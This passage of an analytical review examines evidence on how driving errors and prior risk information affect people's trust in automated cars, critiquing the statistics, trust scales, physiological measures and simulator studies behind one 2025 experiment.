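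The weight of experience may also vary with age. Rovira and colleagues found that younger adults lowered their trust more than older adults after a failure (p = .027). Participants in the 2025 experiment averaged 25 years old, so an older sample might have reacted less to the errors. This inference is tentative because the older participants in the vignette study had volunteered for research and most likely differed from the younger online participants in other ways besides age.

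### What the meta-analyses compare

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) combines the results of many studies and sorts possible influences on trust into those related to the robot, the human and the environment. In experiments, robot performance had the largest average effect (d = 0.71), while human factors had almost none (d = −0.02). In correlational studies, the average correlation with trust was 0.34 for robot performance and 0.09 for human factors.

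The experimental estimates for performance and human factors each rest on only two experiments. The two human-factors experiments had effects of +0.01 and −0.88, which average to −0.02 only if the first receives about 97% of the weight, so that estimate mostly reflects one experiment. Hancock and colleagues warn that the weak results for human factors may reflect a lack of research.

Combining studies does not remove the problem of unequal doses either, because each effect depends on how far apart the original researchers set their conditions. The memory task, for example, produced a moderate or a very large effect depending on which two aids are compared. Researchers can make a robot fail as often as they like, but they usually have to accept their volunteers' existing personalities and attitudes. Correlations also depend on how much each factor varies in the sample, so correlations with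 attitudes will be low if most volunteers have similar ones.

The ranking hardly covers prior beliefs. Hancock and colleagues list existing attitudes towards robots, prior experience and general willingness to trust among the subjects researchers had neglected. They also note that nearly all the studies measured trust once, after a specific interaction, so the results give little evidence of how long any influence lasts.

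Later work gives a less lopsided picture. *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) covered studies from 2011 to 2020 in four categories, with four to eight studies in each. Studies where people depended on a robot of uncertain competence were the most likely to show gains in trust. But this result came from estimating each category's effect separately, and a direct comparison of the categories found no significant difference. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analysis of 65 articles that included automated vehicles, found that characteristics of the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust.

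Hancock's team also updated its own review in 2021. *Evolving Trust in Robots* confirms that human, robot and contextual factors all affect trust. According to *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, the update again found that robot factors influenced trust more than human factors did, but some human factors were now significant, including satisfaction with an interaction with a robot. People can be satisfied with an interaction only after having one, so a "human factor" in these reviews may itself come from experience. Ranking robot factors above human factors is therefore not the same as ranking experience above prior belief.

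## Whether the missing effect of risk information shows that it faded

Premise 4 of the argument drawn from Avetisyan and colleagues is that the clip affected trust and the risk information no longer did. Only the second half is in doubt, because the coefficient behind it (β = −0.04, p = .745) has several possible explanations. The information may have lost its effect by the time participants rated the drives. It may instead have kept a modest effect that a sample of 70 people was too small to detect, or the statistical model may have removed a real effect.

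### How large the remaining effect could be

Trust differed between the low-risk and high-risk groups by 0.27 points after the error clip and 0.23 after the error-free clip, an average of 0.25. The published standard deviations allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty in this average, assuming 23 people in each group.

The calculation also needs the correlation between a person's two ratings. The paper doesn't report it, but it can be estimated from the standard error of the clip's effect, which is 0.12. With 70 people, this implies that the difference between a person's two ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.0 (0.12 × √70). The standard deviation would have been 1.12 if the ratings had been uncorrelated, so the correlation was about 0.2.

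If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two ratings and r is their correlation, the variance of a person's average rating is

(s₁² + s₂² + 2·r·s₁·s₂)/4

This comes to 0.359 in the low-risk group and 0.258 in the high-risk group. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then √(0.359/23 + 0.258/23) = 0.164, and the 95% confidence interval is

0.25 ± 2.02 × 0.164, or −0.08 to 0.58

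The assumed correlation makes little difference to the interval, which runs from −0.05 to 0.55 with a correlation of zero and from −0.12 to 0.62 with a correlation of 0.5.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of statistical practice (Patra and Jha, 2026), describes a confidence interval as the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. Here that range includes both zero and an effect of about 0.6 points, a third as large as the clip's. The best estimate is 0.25 points, about a seventh of the clip's effect.

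If the true difference were 0.25 points, an experiment of this size would have had about a 32% chance (its statistical power) of producing a significant result. The observed difference had to exceed 0.33 points to be significant, so the researchers could have detected a true difference of 0.25 only if chance had exaggerated it.

The sample needed for 80% power follows from a standard approximation, in which d is the effect divided by the standard deviation of people's average ratings:

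n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

Detecting an effect of 0.25 points (d = 0.25/0.555 = 0.45) with 80% power would take about 80 people per group, or about 97 if the two ratings had a correlation of 0.5. With 23 per group, the experiment had 80% power only for effects of about 0.47 points or more.

Samples like this one are common in psychology. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, treats d = 0.4 as a typical effect in the field and calculates that detecting it requires two groups of 100. Researchers tend to test far fewer people, partly because they expect larger effects than they find.

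The experiment is even less informative about whether the information mattered more after errors than after good driving. The two differences, 0.27 and 0.23, are 0.04 apart, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.6.

### Why the clip's effect was easier to measure

Every participant rated both clips, so the researchers could subtract one rating from the other for each person. This removes the effect of some people rating generously, since they will tend to rate both drives highly. Comparing the low-risk and high-risk groups does not remove it, so if a few extra generous raters happened to land in the low-risk group, its higher average would look like an effect of the risk information. Random assignment makes such an imbalance equally likely in either direction, but in groups of 23 it can still be sizeable.

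Suppose for simplicity that all ratings have the same variance, σ². The squared standard errors of the two comparisons are then

clip: 2σ²(1 − r)/70

information: σ²(1 + r)/23

A higher correlation (r) between a person's two ratings makes the estimate of the clip's effect more precise and the estimate of the information's effect less precise. If r were 0.8, the sampling variance of the information's effect would be nearly 14 times that of the clip's effect. At 0.2 it is only 2.3 times as large, partly because the comparison of clips uses all 70 people, while the comparison of low-risk with high-risk information uses only 46. With the actual standard deviations, the standard errors are 0.12 for the clip's effect and 0.16 for the information's effect.

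The clip's effect would have been significant even without the within-person design. If half the participants had watched one clip and half the other, the standard error would have been about 0.19, and an effect of 1.85 points would still have been nearly ten standard errors from zero. The design does matter for the risk information, where a small effect could easily be missed.

Researchers can't easily give the same person both kinds of information, because the first crash rate the person hears could still affect how they respond to the second. They can recover some precision by adjusting for differences between people that existed before the experiment. Avetisyan and colleagues adjusted for dispositional trust, which they measured before showing the videos, but they also adjusted for initial learned trust, which they measured afterwards.

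### Adjusting for something the information had changed

The risk information could affect later trust in two ways. It could change initial learned trust, which then influenced how much people trusted the car after the clips. It could also affect later trust without changing answers on the initial learned trust questionnaire, for example by making people watch more carefully for mistakes. Holding initial learned trust constant excludes the first effect and leaves only the second. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls the resulting error over-control bias.

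Two hypothetical groups each have equal numbers of people at three levels of initial learned trust. In both groups, each person's trust after the clips equals 3 plus a quarter of their initial learned trust, whichever video they watched.

| Initial learned trust | Later trust, high-risk group | Later trust, low-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.75 | no one |
| 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
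| 6 | no one | 4.50 |
| Group average | 4.00 | 4.25 |

The information changed initial learned trust by one point, and 0.25 points of that difference remain after the clips. But people with the same initial learned trust have the same later trust whichever group they are in. A regression that adjusts for initial learned trust would therefore estimate the effect of information as zero, even though the information caused the entire remaining difference.

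The invented numbers may be close to what happened. The published coefficient for initial learned trust is −0.249, but the group averages suggest that the minus sign is a mistake. If the low-risk group was one point ahead in initial learned trust, a positive coefficient would add about 0.25 points to its later trust. That would account for the observed difference and leave the risk information with almost no direct effect, as the paper reports. With a negative coefficient, the same lead would lower later trust by about 0.25 points, and the information would need a direct effect of about half a point to produce the published averages.

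Avetisyan and colleagues write in their discussion that the risk information had no significant "direct effect" on trust after the drives, which fairly describes an adjusted coefficient. But their conclusion that experience outweighed prior beliefs depends on the total effect, direct and indirect combined. The methods section describes an analysis of variance for trust that would have tested the total effect, but the paper does not report the result.

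The adjusted coefficient may not measure the direct effect correctly. Two participants might both score 4 on initial learned trust, one after the high-risk video and one after the low-risk video. If the first video lowers scores by half a point and the second raises them by half a point, they would have scored 4.5 and 3.5 without any video. The comparison is therefore between someone fairly enthusiastic about automated cars and someone fairly sceptical. If enthusiasts also give higher ratings after the clips, the high-risk group will look more trusting than it should, and the estimated benefit of reassuring information will be too small. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) notes that this problem, known as collider bias, occurs even in randomised trials. Adjusting for dispositional trust as well should reduce the bias here, but only to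 the extent that the questionnaire captures people's enthusiasm.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, demonstrated the problem with real data. They recruited 1,234 people online and showed them a short biography of a Colorado supreme court judge. Some versions added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. This lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.214 points on a four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.127 to 0.301). The researchers then adjusted for how far participants thought their politics were from the judge's, which they had asked about after the biography. The estimated effect shrank to 0.057 and was no longer significant. Among participants who felt politically close to the judge, it changed direction.

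Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experiments published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014 adjusted for, or selected people by, something the treatment could have changed. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces the rule against doing this to papers from 1957 and 1984.

An estimate can have a narrow confidence interval around zero and still miss a real effect if the analysis adjusts for a variable on the causal path. *DoWhy* (2021), a paper on software for causal analysis, gives an example in which this mistake produces a precise estimate of zero when the true effect is 10. The analyst could not detect the mistake from the estimate alone. In the trust experiment, the published coefficient and p-value imply a standard error of about 0.12 and an interval from roughly −0.28 to 0.20, which looks like fairly good evidence that the information hardly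 mattered but could not rule out the same mistake. The result is also hard to interpret because comparing three groups takes two coefficients, and the paper on the experiment reports only one, without stating which groups it compares.

Montgomery and colleagues advise researchers to adjust only for things measured before the treatment. Here that would mean keeping dispositional trust in the model and leaving out initial learned trust. But asking more questions beforehand can change how people react to the treatment. For example, asking participants to estimate crash rates before they watch a video about crashes might make the video more memorable. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse this trade-off in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*.

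However, the adjustment is not the only reason for the missing effect. The interval from −0.08 to 0.58 comes from unadjusted averages and also includes zero. Its p-value is about .13, well below the published .745 but still not significant.

### Not significant and negligible

To conclude that an effect is negligible, researchers must decide how small it would have to be not to matter. Patra and Jha give the example of a school district that tests a reading app and decides in advance that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the cost. If the trial finds no significant gain (p = .30), the district still can't conclude that the app makes no worthwhile difference, because the trial may have been too small to detect one.

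An equivalence test can show that an effect is too small to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual version, which consists of two one-sided tests. An ordinary test checks whether the data would be surprising if the true effect were zero. Here, one test checks whether the data would be surprising if the true effect were as large as the smallest effect that matters, and the other does the same for an equally large effect in the opposite direction. If both are significant, researchers can reject any effect that large or larger in either direction. This is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those two effect sizes. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error rate.

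The 90% interval for the difference between low-risk and high-risk information runs from about −0.03 to 0.53 points. Avetisyan and colleagues set no limit for a negligible effect, and choosing one after seeing the data makes it easy to pick a limit that gives the desired result. Lakens suggests that researchers without theoretical or practical guidance use the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect, which was about 0.47 points here. The upper end of the interval is just above that limit, so the test narrowly fails to show that the effect is negligible. The effect is also not significantly different from zero, and Lakens calls such a result "undetermined".

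The 90% interval excludes an effect of 0.62 points, which is a third of the clip's effect. The data therefore support the claim that the information mattered less than a third as much as the clip under these conditions, but not the stronger claim that it mattered less than a quarter as much.

Showing that an effect is small usually takes many people. If the information had no effect, a study would need about 85 people per group, by Lakens's formula, to have an 80% chance of excluding differences of 0.25 points or more. Brysbaert calculates that excluding effects above 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call small, takes two groups of 430 people.

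A Bayesian analysis can provide evidence for no effect without setting a limit, but here it is no more conclusive. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Suppose one hypothesis is that the information had no effect, and the other that it had an effect drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of half a point. The data are about 0.9 times as likely under the second as under the first, so they hardly favour either. Standard deviations of 0.25 and 1 point give ratios of about 1.2 and 0.5, which are also weak evidence.

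### How much the effect shrank

The best defense of Avetisyan and colleagues' conclusion is that it holds even if the risk information still had some effect, as long as the information had become much less important than the driving. The evidence for this is better than the evidence that the effect fell to zero.

Finding a significant effect of the clip and a non-significant effect of the information is not enough to show that the two effects differ, as Gelman (2005) warns in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. The experiment on forewarned malfunctions had this problem. Here, though, the clip's effect was probably between 1.6 and 2.1 points and the information's was probably no more than 0.6, so the two intervals are far apart.

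The information also had a much larger effect at first. Just after the videos, the low-risk and high-risk groups differed in initial learned trust by roughly 1.8 to 2.1 standard deviations. After the clips, they differed by about 0.3 standard deviations following the error clip and 0.4 following the error-free one. Even the upper end of the 95% interval, 0.58 points, is only about 0.8 standard deviations. If the two measures of trust were interchangeable, more than half of the original effect would almost certainly have disappeared, with a best estimate of about four fifths. But the first measure concerned automated vehicles in general and the second concerned one particular drive, which may explain part of the apparent decline.

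The heart-rate recordings seem at first to show that the information was still affecting people during the clips. Avetisyan and colleagues compared the high-risk and low-risk groups in each ten-second segment and found significant differences in nearly all segments of the error-free clip. In the error clip, the low-risk group's heart rate rose when the car began making navigation errors, while the high-risk group's fell. The researchers inferred that earlier risk information changed how sensitive people were to failures. If they are right, this counts against Premise 4, because the information still mattered after its effect on the trust ratings had apparently gone.

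The heart-rate evidence is weaker than it looks. Average heart rate over the clips did not differ significantly between the information groups (F(2,67) = 0.46, p = .636). Opposite differences at different moments could partly cancel out in an average, but the gaps between groups were often only about five beats per minute. Heart rates commonly vary by ten beats or more from person to person, so a gap that small between groups of about 23 would not normally be significant. The segment tests may have treated many readings from the same person as independent, which would make small differences seem far more certain than they were.

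Having participants answer the ten-item questionnaire on initial learned trust again after the second clip would show whether the information's effect faded, because the researchers could compare the groups on the same scale before and after the driving. To separate the effect of the driving from that of time, some participants in each information group could watch half an hour of film unrelated to cars instead of the two clips. If the gap in trust between the information groups closed just as quickly among these participants, time alone would explain the decline. If it closed only among those who watched the car, the driving would be responsible.

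## Whether the ratings measure trust or judge the drive

Premise 3 of the argument is that the ratings people gave after the two clips measured their trust. Trust is different from a judgment of the drive, since a passenger can think that a robotaxi handled a junction badly and still book another one the next morning. If the ratings mainly recorded how well people thought the car had driven, it is not surprising that the clip had a large effect and a crash statistic heard earlier had hardly any.

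### The six items

Avetisyan and colleagues measured trust after each clip with the STS-AD, which averages ratings on six items. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a 2021 experiment by some of the same researchers, gives the items' wording, slightly shortened here.

| Item | Statement | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I trust the automation in this situation | Trust |
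| 2 | I would have performed better than the car | Quality of the driving |
| 3 | The car performs well enough for me to do other things | Willingness to rely on the car |
| 4 | The situation was risky | Danger of the situation |
| 5 | The car made an unsafe judgement | Quality of the driving |
| 6 | The car reacted appropriately to its surroundings | Quality of the driving |

Only item 1 is directly about trust. Item 3 is about reliance, but the reason for relying on the car is still its performance. Agreement with items 2, 4 and 5 counts against the car, so researchers must reverse those scores before averaging. The wording varies between studies. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), for example, item 5 states that the car made a safe judgement.

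The average can fall a long way without any change in trust. Suppose someone's answers to the three items about driving are each 3 points less favourable after the error clip than after the error-free clip, and their answer about risk is 2 points less favourable. Their answers to items 1 and 3 stay the same. The score is then lower by

(3 × 3 + 2)/6 = 1.83 points

which is almost exactly the effect of the clip in the 2025 experiment. This is an extreme case and probably not what happened, because in the 2021 experiment the answers to all six items, including item 1, depended on how often the car failed. But Avetisyan and colleagues published only the overall averages, so nobody can tell from their paper how much of the 1.85 points came from items 1 and 3.

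Suppose the San Francisco passenger's next robotaxi stops behind a double-parked van and waits for two minutes. The passenger would have driven round it, and the car did not react appropriately. If they answer honestly, they have to score the car lower on items 2 and 6, even if the delay doesn't affect whether they book again.

Conversely, scores on the STS-AD did not change significantly when Payre and colleagues made a car's screen display a ransom demand while the car drove normally. Many people would hesitate to get into a car that appeared to have been hacked, but four of the scale's six items concern the driving or the traffic situation, and neither had changed.

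The scale's developers wanted it to respond to visible failures. Holthausen's (2020) dissertation, *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*, compared scores after a video of a near-failure with scores after videos without one, and treated the difference as evidence that the scale worked. That is reasonable for a measure of situational trust, which ought to depend on the situation. But the scale is poorly suited to judging whether driving errors or general beliefs about risk matter more, because it was accepted partly for its sensitivity to errors.

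One defence of the scale is that trust is based partly on performance, as Lee and See hold. But *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) separates trust from perceived trustworthiness, a person's assessment of the system's qualities. In those terms, items 2, 5 and 6 measure perceived trustworthiness in one situation. Perceived trustworthiness and trust normally go together, but a passenger may trust a clumsy car enough to use it.

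The ratings of perceived risk in the 2025 experiment do not provide independent confirmation, since the risk and trust scales overlap. The risk scale covered reliability and uncertainty about performance as well as accident risk and safety, and the trust scale included an item about risk. Ratings on two scales that overlap so much would probably vary across the clips in a similar way.

### The same drives on a different scale

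The most common alternative is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Its statements describe a system as, for example, dependable, reliable or deceptive, and none mentions a particular situation. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people in the United States watch one video of an automated car and one of a chatbot, and rate each on both scales. About half saw the car drive safely through a city, and the others saw it approach a pedestrian crossing, apparently without slowing for someone about to cross. The table gives the ratings of the car, all on scales from 1 to 7, with the last column calculated from the published standard deviations.

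| Measure | Safe drive | Failure | Difference | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-AD | 4.58 | 1.52 | 3.06 | 2.8 |
| Jian scale, trust items | 4.10 | 2.06 | 2.04 | 1.6 |
| Jian scale, distrust items | 2.90 | 4.95 | 2.05 | 1.6 |

The failure changed the STS-AD score 1.5 times as much as it changed the score on Jian's trust items. If the same ratio held for the clips in the 2025 experiment, their effect would be about 1.2 points on Jian's scale instead of 1.85, which is still large. It is less clear whether the risk information would have had a more lasting effect on answers to general statements. The failure clip came from material that the STS-AD's developers had used, so it may suit that scale particularly well.

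The two scales measure much the same thing. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same data, gives a correlation of 0.86 between situational trust and Jian's trust items across the car and chatbot clips. Some of this correlation arises because both scores fall after a failure. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of about 0.74 among people who watched the same clip. People who watched the same drive gave different STS-AD scores, and these differences largely matched their answers to more general statements about trust, so the score reflects more than the quality of the drive.

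Jian and colleagues designed their scale with trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, but Scharowski and colleagues found that the items fit two related dimensions better and recommend scoring them separately. A first-time passenger may neither trust nor distrust a robotaxi much, because they know nothing about it. A single score would not distinguish this passenger from one who has good reason to be suspicious.

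Ratings can follow a system's performance even when the scale uses general statements. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, a 2025 validation study, McGrath, Lack and colleagues gave 270 people a written description of an AI system that had worked well or badly. Among those who read about a self-driving car, average scores on Jian's scale differed by 1.6 standard deviations between the two versions, the same difference as in the video study.

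McGrath and colleagues also asked whether people intended to follow the system's recommendations. Only the trust score significantly predicted this intention when the researchers also accounted for which description people had read and their age, gender, education and general tendency to trust. Jian's scale therefore seems to capture something about future reliance that the system's performance does not explain. However, people answered the two questionnaires one after the other, which probably strengthened the connection. A similar item-by-item test of the STS-AD would show whether the items about driving predict anything beyond what items 1 and 3 predict.

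The type of error may also matter. *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used Jian's scale with 13 participants after normal, aggressive and hesitant drives in a simulator. Aggressive driving, which included hitting the kerb, lowered trust significantly (p < .01). Hesitant driving, with long stops and early braking, did not (p = .77), though the study was too small to rule out a moderate loss of trust. Much of the error clip in the 2025 experiment shows a car hesitating and waiting, so the clip's effect on Jian's scale might have been smaller than the video study suggests.

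The other common approach is to ask a single question about trust many times, as Ebinger and colleagues did. This avoids averaging trust with other judgements, and it interrupts people less. McGrath and colleagues warn that a 12-item questionnaire can itself influence how people interact with a system, which is why they developed a three-item version of Jian's scale. But single questions written for different studies are hard to compare, and with only one item researchers can't check what people took "trust" to mean. Someone who has just felt the car swerve, for example, may rate the swerve instead of their trust in the car.

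Even so, single ratings are some of the best evidence for Premise 3. In Ebinger and colleagues' experiment, they fell by about a third after a failure, although none of the questions was about whether the car had driven well. Visible errors evidently lower what people themselves call trust. The STS-AD probably exaggerates the fall, and its scores are of little use for predicting how people will behave on the next trip.

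### Ratings and choices

The 2021 experiment compared what people said about an automated car with what they chose to do. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues recruited 42 university students, who took part online. They randomly assigned half to an "overtrust" group, which first watched ten clips of an automated car succeeding, and half to an "undertrust" group, which first watched ten clips of it failing. Everyone then watched 20 more clips, in which the car failed one, four or six times (95%, 80% or 70% accuracy). Each participant did this in three sessions held two days apart, one for each level of accuracy, with the same type of opening clips each time.

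The clips lasted about 26 seconds and showed situations such as a broken-down lorry or a pedestrian crossing the road. Each clip paused before the car reacted, and participants chose whether to take over. They then saw what the car did and could change their choice. They filled in the STS-AD after every clip from the tenth onward.

The ratings adjusted quickly. In the 70% sessions, the groups' average scores after the ten opening clips were 5.45 and 1.56, a gap of 3.89 points. After one more clip, which lasted less than half a minute, they were 4.33 and 3.30, a gap of 1.03. The gap had shrunk by nearly three quarters. That is easier to explain if people were mostly rating the clip they had just seen than if their trust in the car had changed so much.

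Over the 20 test clips, ratings depended strongly on accuracy (F(2,80) = 144.8, p < .001) but not significantly on the opening clips (p = .344). When the researchers analysed the items separately, the groups still differed on item 1, about trust (p = .045), and item 5, about unsafe judgement (p = .040). Neither result would survive a correction for testing six items, and item 5 is about the driving, so the results don't show that the direct question about trust retained a difference that the other items lost.

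For the choices, the researchers calculated two fractions for each participant:

agreement fraction = clips in which the first choice matched the car's performance / N

switch fraction = clips in which the final choice differed from the first / N

where N is the number of clips. A choice matched the car's performance if the participant left the driving to a car that then succeeded, or took over from a car that then failed. The results were the reverse of those for the ratings. Accuracy had no significant effect on either fraction, but the overtrust group had a higher agreement fraction (p = .006) and the undertrust group a higher switch fraction (p = .003).

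The agreement fraction depends on whether N includes the ten opening clips. For a participant who never takes over in a session with 80% accuracy, the fraction is 16/20 (80%) in either group if only the 20 test clips count. If all 30 clips count, it is 26/30 (87%) in the overtrust group and 16/30 (53%) in the undertrust group, even though the participant behaves the same way. The paper says that the analysis of the ratings left out the opening clips, but it doesn't say this about the fractions, and it defines N as the total number of scenarios.

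Ayoub and colleagues report the opening clips separately. The groups' agreement fractions did not differ significantly in those clips, so including them would probably not explain the later difference in agreement. The groups' switch fractions already differed (p = .004), so including the opening clips could account for some or all of the later difference in switching.

The fractions are also imperfect measures of reliance. The car failed only in bad weather, such as fog or snow, and only three of the scenarios in which it succeeded had bad weather. Someone who took over whenever the weather was bad would have a high agreement fraction because they were good at spotting trouble, not because they trusted the car. A switch is also ambiguous, because it can be a decision to take over or to leave the car alone. The share of clips in which people first chose to take over would be easier to interpret.

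The timing of the questions may explain the contrast. Participants made their first choice before they knew what the car would do, so they had to rely on their prior beliefs about it. They gave their ratings after seeing the outcome, which was most of what they needed to answer items 2, 5 and 6. In the 2025 experiment, participants also rated trust only after each clip ended. If the researchers had stopped the clip as the car approached the closed lane and asked who would take over, the risk information might have had a visible effect.

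However, the 2021 experiment set older experience of the car, from the opening clips, against newer experience. Its results therefore can't show that a belief acquired from reading would affect choices in the same way. They do suggest that an earlier influence can disappear from STS-AD ratings while still affecting what people do. The simulator experiment in which introductory information changed how soon drivers took over is better evidence about information, and it also measured behaviour.

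Behaviour is an imperfect measure of trust too. Li, Hu and colleagues point out that it also depends on workload and on decisions about the task. The drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' study may have watched the road more in heavy rain regardless of how much they trusted the car. In the 2021 experiment, taking over meant only giving an answer on a screen, which involved no effort or danger.

### Heart rate and skin conductance

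Physiological recordings don't require anyone to interpret a question, so they might seem to avoid these problems. Participants in the 2025 experiment wore a heart-rate sensor on one ear and electrodes on one palm. The electrodes recorded skin conductance, which rises when sweat glands become active.

Averaged over a whole clip, heart rate was higher when the car made errors (F(1,67) = 5.83, p = .019), but skin conductance did not differ significantly (p = .479). The risk information had no significant effect on average skin conductance (p = .618) or average heart rate. But the high-risk and low-risk groups differed significantly in many of the ten-second segments, in skin conductance as well as heart rate. Avetisyan and colleagues left the control group out of the segment comparison and do not mention correcting for the number of tests.

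The error clip had about 86 segments. If the information had no effect, each segment's test would still have a 5% chance of a significant result, so about four would be significant by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about 99%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.06% here.

If the segments were independent, luck of this kind would not produce significant differences in most of them, but they are far from independent. A person whose heart beats fast in one ten-second segment will usually have a fast heartbeat in the next. If several people with naturally fast hearts happen to be in the low-risk group, that group's average may be higher for minutes at a time. If every segment contained the same information, there would be a 5% chance that all 86 were significant by luck,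 and otherwise none would be, so 86 significant segments would be no stronger evidence than one. The researchers had also smoothed the signals with a ten-second moving average, so neighbouring segments shared some data.

Counting repeated readings as independent could explain why the segments differed when the whole-clip averages didn't, whereas correlation between segments does not. The sensor took 128 readings a second, or 1,280 per person in each segment. If the standard deviation of heart rate between people is 10 beats per minute, two groups of 23 must differ by about 6 beats per minute for the difference to be significant. If a test wrongly counts every reading as a separate person, a difference of less than 0.2 beats per minute is enough.

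The skin-conductance results are especially hard to reconcile. Avetisyan and colleagues report consistently higher responses in the low-risk group during errors, with significant differences in most segments. But their F of 0.49 for the effect of information implies that no two groups' averages over both clips differed by more than about one standard error. A better analysis would randomly reassign participants to the two groups thousands of times and count how often chance produced at least as many significant segments as the real grouping. This keeps each person's recording intact, so it accounts for the correlation between segments.

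Even a reliable difference in these signals would not necessarily be a difference in trust. van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, note that skin conductance and heart activity each respond similarly to feeling unsafe, motion sickness and workload. Heart rate also has to be observed for longer than skin conductance, which makes it less suitable for brief events. Facial expressions were no more useful in their simulator. Of 24 people whose faces the software could analyse, 15 showed no detectable reaction to the critical event, and the software classified the expressions of 8 of the other 9 as happy.

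Avetisyan and colleagues interpreted a rise in the low-risk group's heart rate during the errors as "a momentary breach of trust". But in *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022), some of the same researchers had found that a high maximum heart rate predicted more trust. They drew on earlier research in which heart rate fell when people took in information from their surroundings and rose when they shut it out. If the same applies here, the high-risk group's heart rate may have fallen during the errors because the warning had made them watch the car more closely.

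## Watching a video, driving a simulator and being at risk

In the 2025 experiment, Avetisyan and colleagues paid each participant $20 to watch two recorded rides on a 27-inch monitor in a laboratory; none rode in an automated car. Premise 2 of the researchers' argument is that watching the rides was experience of the system. But the risk information was also a video, so one could equally call the experiment a comparison of two kinds of information, one about automated vehicles in general and the other about two particular rides. In their 2021 experiment, some of the same researchers had used video clips to set people's starting level of trust.

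### What each kind of exposure supplies

People can learn about an automated car in at least five ways, which differ in what they let a person see, do and lose.

| Exposure | Observation | Control | Consequences | Bodily danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a description | Someone else's account | None | None | None |
| Watching a clip | Events that someone else selected | None | None | None |
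| Driving a simulator | Events that researchers staged, with little or no motion | Yes | A virtual crash, sometimes lost money | None, apart from nausea |
| Riding as a passenger | A whole ride, with motion and sound | Very little | Delay or injury | Yes |
| Supervising a real car | A whole drive, with motion and sound | Yes | Delay, injury or blame for a crash | Yes |

Watching a video of an automated car is a minimal form of experience. It can change dynamic learned trust because it shows what a particular car did, which a crash rate does not. But trust also requires vulnerability, and someone watching a video, or watching a robotaxi from a balcony, loses nothing if they are wrong about the car.

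Clips also differ from rides in how they reach people. Like a news report, a clip can show how a car fails, but it gives little evidence of how often. Suppose a company has given a million rides, and a passenger doesn't know whether one in 50 goes badly or one in 5,000. A bad first ride would be 100 times as likely at the higher rate, so having one is strong evidence for that rate. But there would be 20,000 bad rides at the higher rate and 200 at the lower one, so a video of a bad ride almost certainly exists either way, and coming across it hardly helps the passenger tell which rate is right.

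Simulators give drivers control, although researchers still choose the events. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision passengers, notes that most simulators rely mainly on vision and don't reproduce sound, motion, smell or traffic realistically. Some researchers therefore use "Wizard-of-Oz" rides on real roads, in which a human secretly drives a car that appears to drive itself. One set-up gives the participant a steering wheel that does nothing, and another hides the driver behind a large screen. These rides provide real motion and traffic, but the risk participants face is that of riding with a human driver.

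### Do simulators and real cars produce the same trust?

Morgan, Williams and colleagues (2018) make the most direct comparison in *Trust in an Autonomously driven Simulator and Vehicle Performing Maneuvers*. They recruited 46 people aged 22 to 78 to ride in a real automated car on a university campus and in a simulator that used the same decision-making software. Participants rode around a ten-minute circuit up to three times on each platform and rated their trust from 0 to 10 after every turn at a T-junction.

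Average trust was 7.86 in the simulator and 7.76 in the car. Morgan and colleagues had expected more trust in the simulator because it stands still. This held for left turns out of a side road, where trust was significantly higher in the simulator (p < .001). The published statistics imply a difference of about 0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 1.1. Trust did not differ significantly between the platforms for right turns.

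The real car wasn't very dangerous, since it went no faster than 20 mph, a safety driver could take control, and marshals stood around the circuit. The simulator moved jerkily at some junctions and made some people feel sick. Eleven of the 46 participants did not finish all three simulator circuits, and the comparison covers only the 37 who completed at least two. If the people who felt sick also trusted the simulator less, leaving them out raised average trust in it.

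Morgan and colleagues also measured people's general trust in technology, which correlated with trust after the various turns at 0.28 to 0.54 in the simulator and 0.35 to 0.50 in the real car. General trust therefore seems to have mattered about as much on the road as in the simulator. However, the volunteers had answered an advertisement for a study of automated vehicles, so probably few of them strongly opposed the technology.

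In *Portobello*, Bu, Li and colleagues (2024) ran one study twice with the same 32 people. In the laboratory, participants sat in a modified Fiat 500 in front of three projector screens. On the road, they rode through part of Roosevelt Island in New York, wearing a headset that added virtual pedestrians to live video of the street. In both versions, the car stopped at pedestrian crossings and asked the participant through a phone whether it was safe to proceed.

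| Rating (1 to 5) | Laboratory | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.52 | 3.71 |
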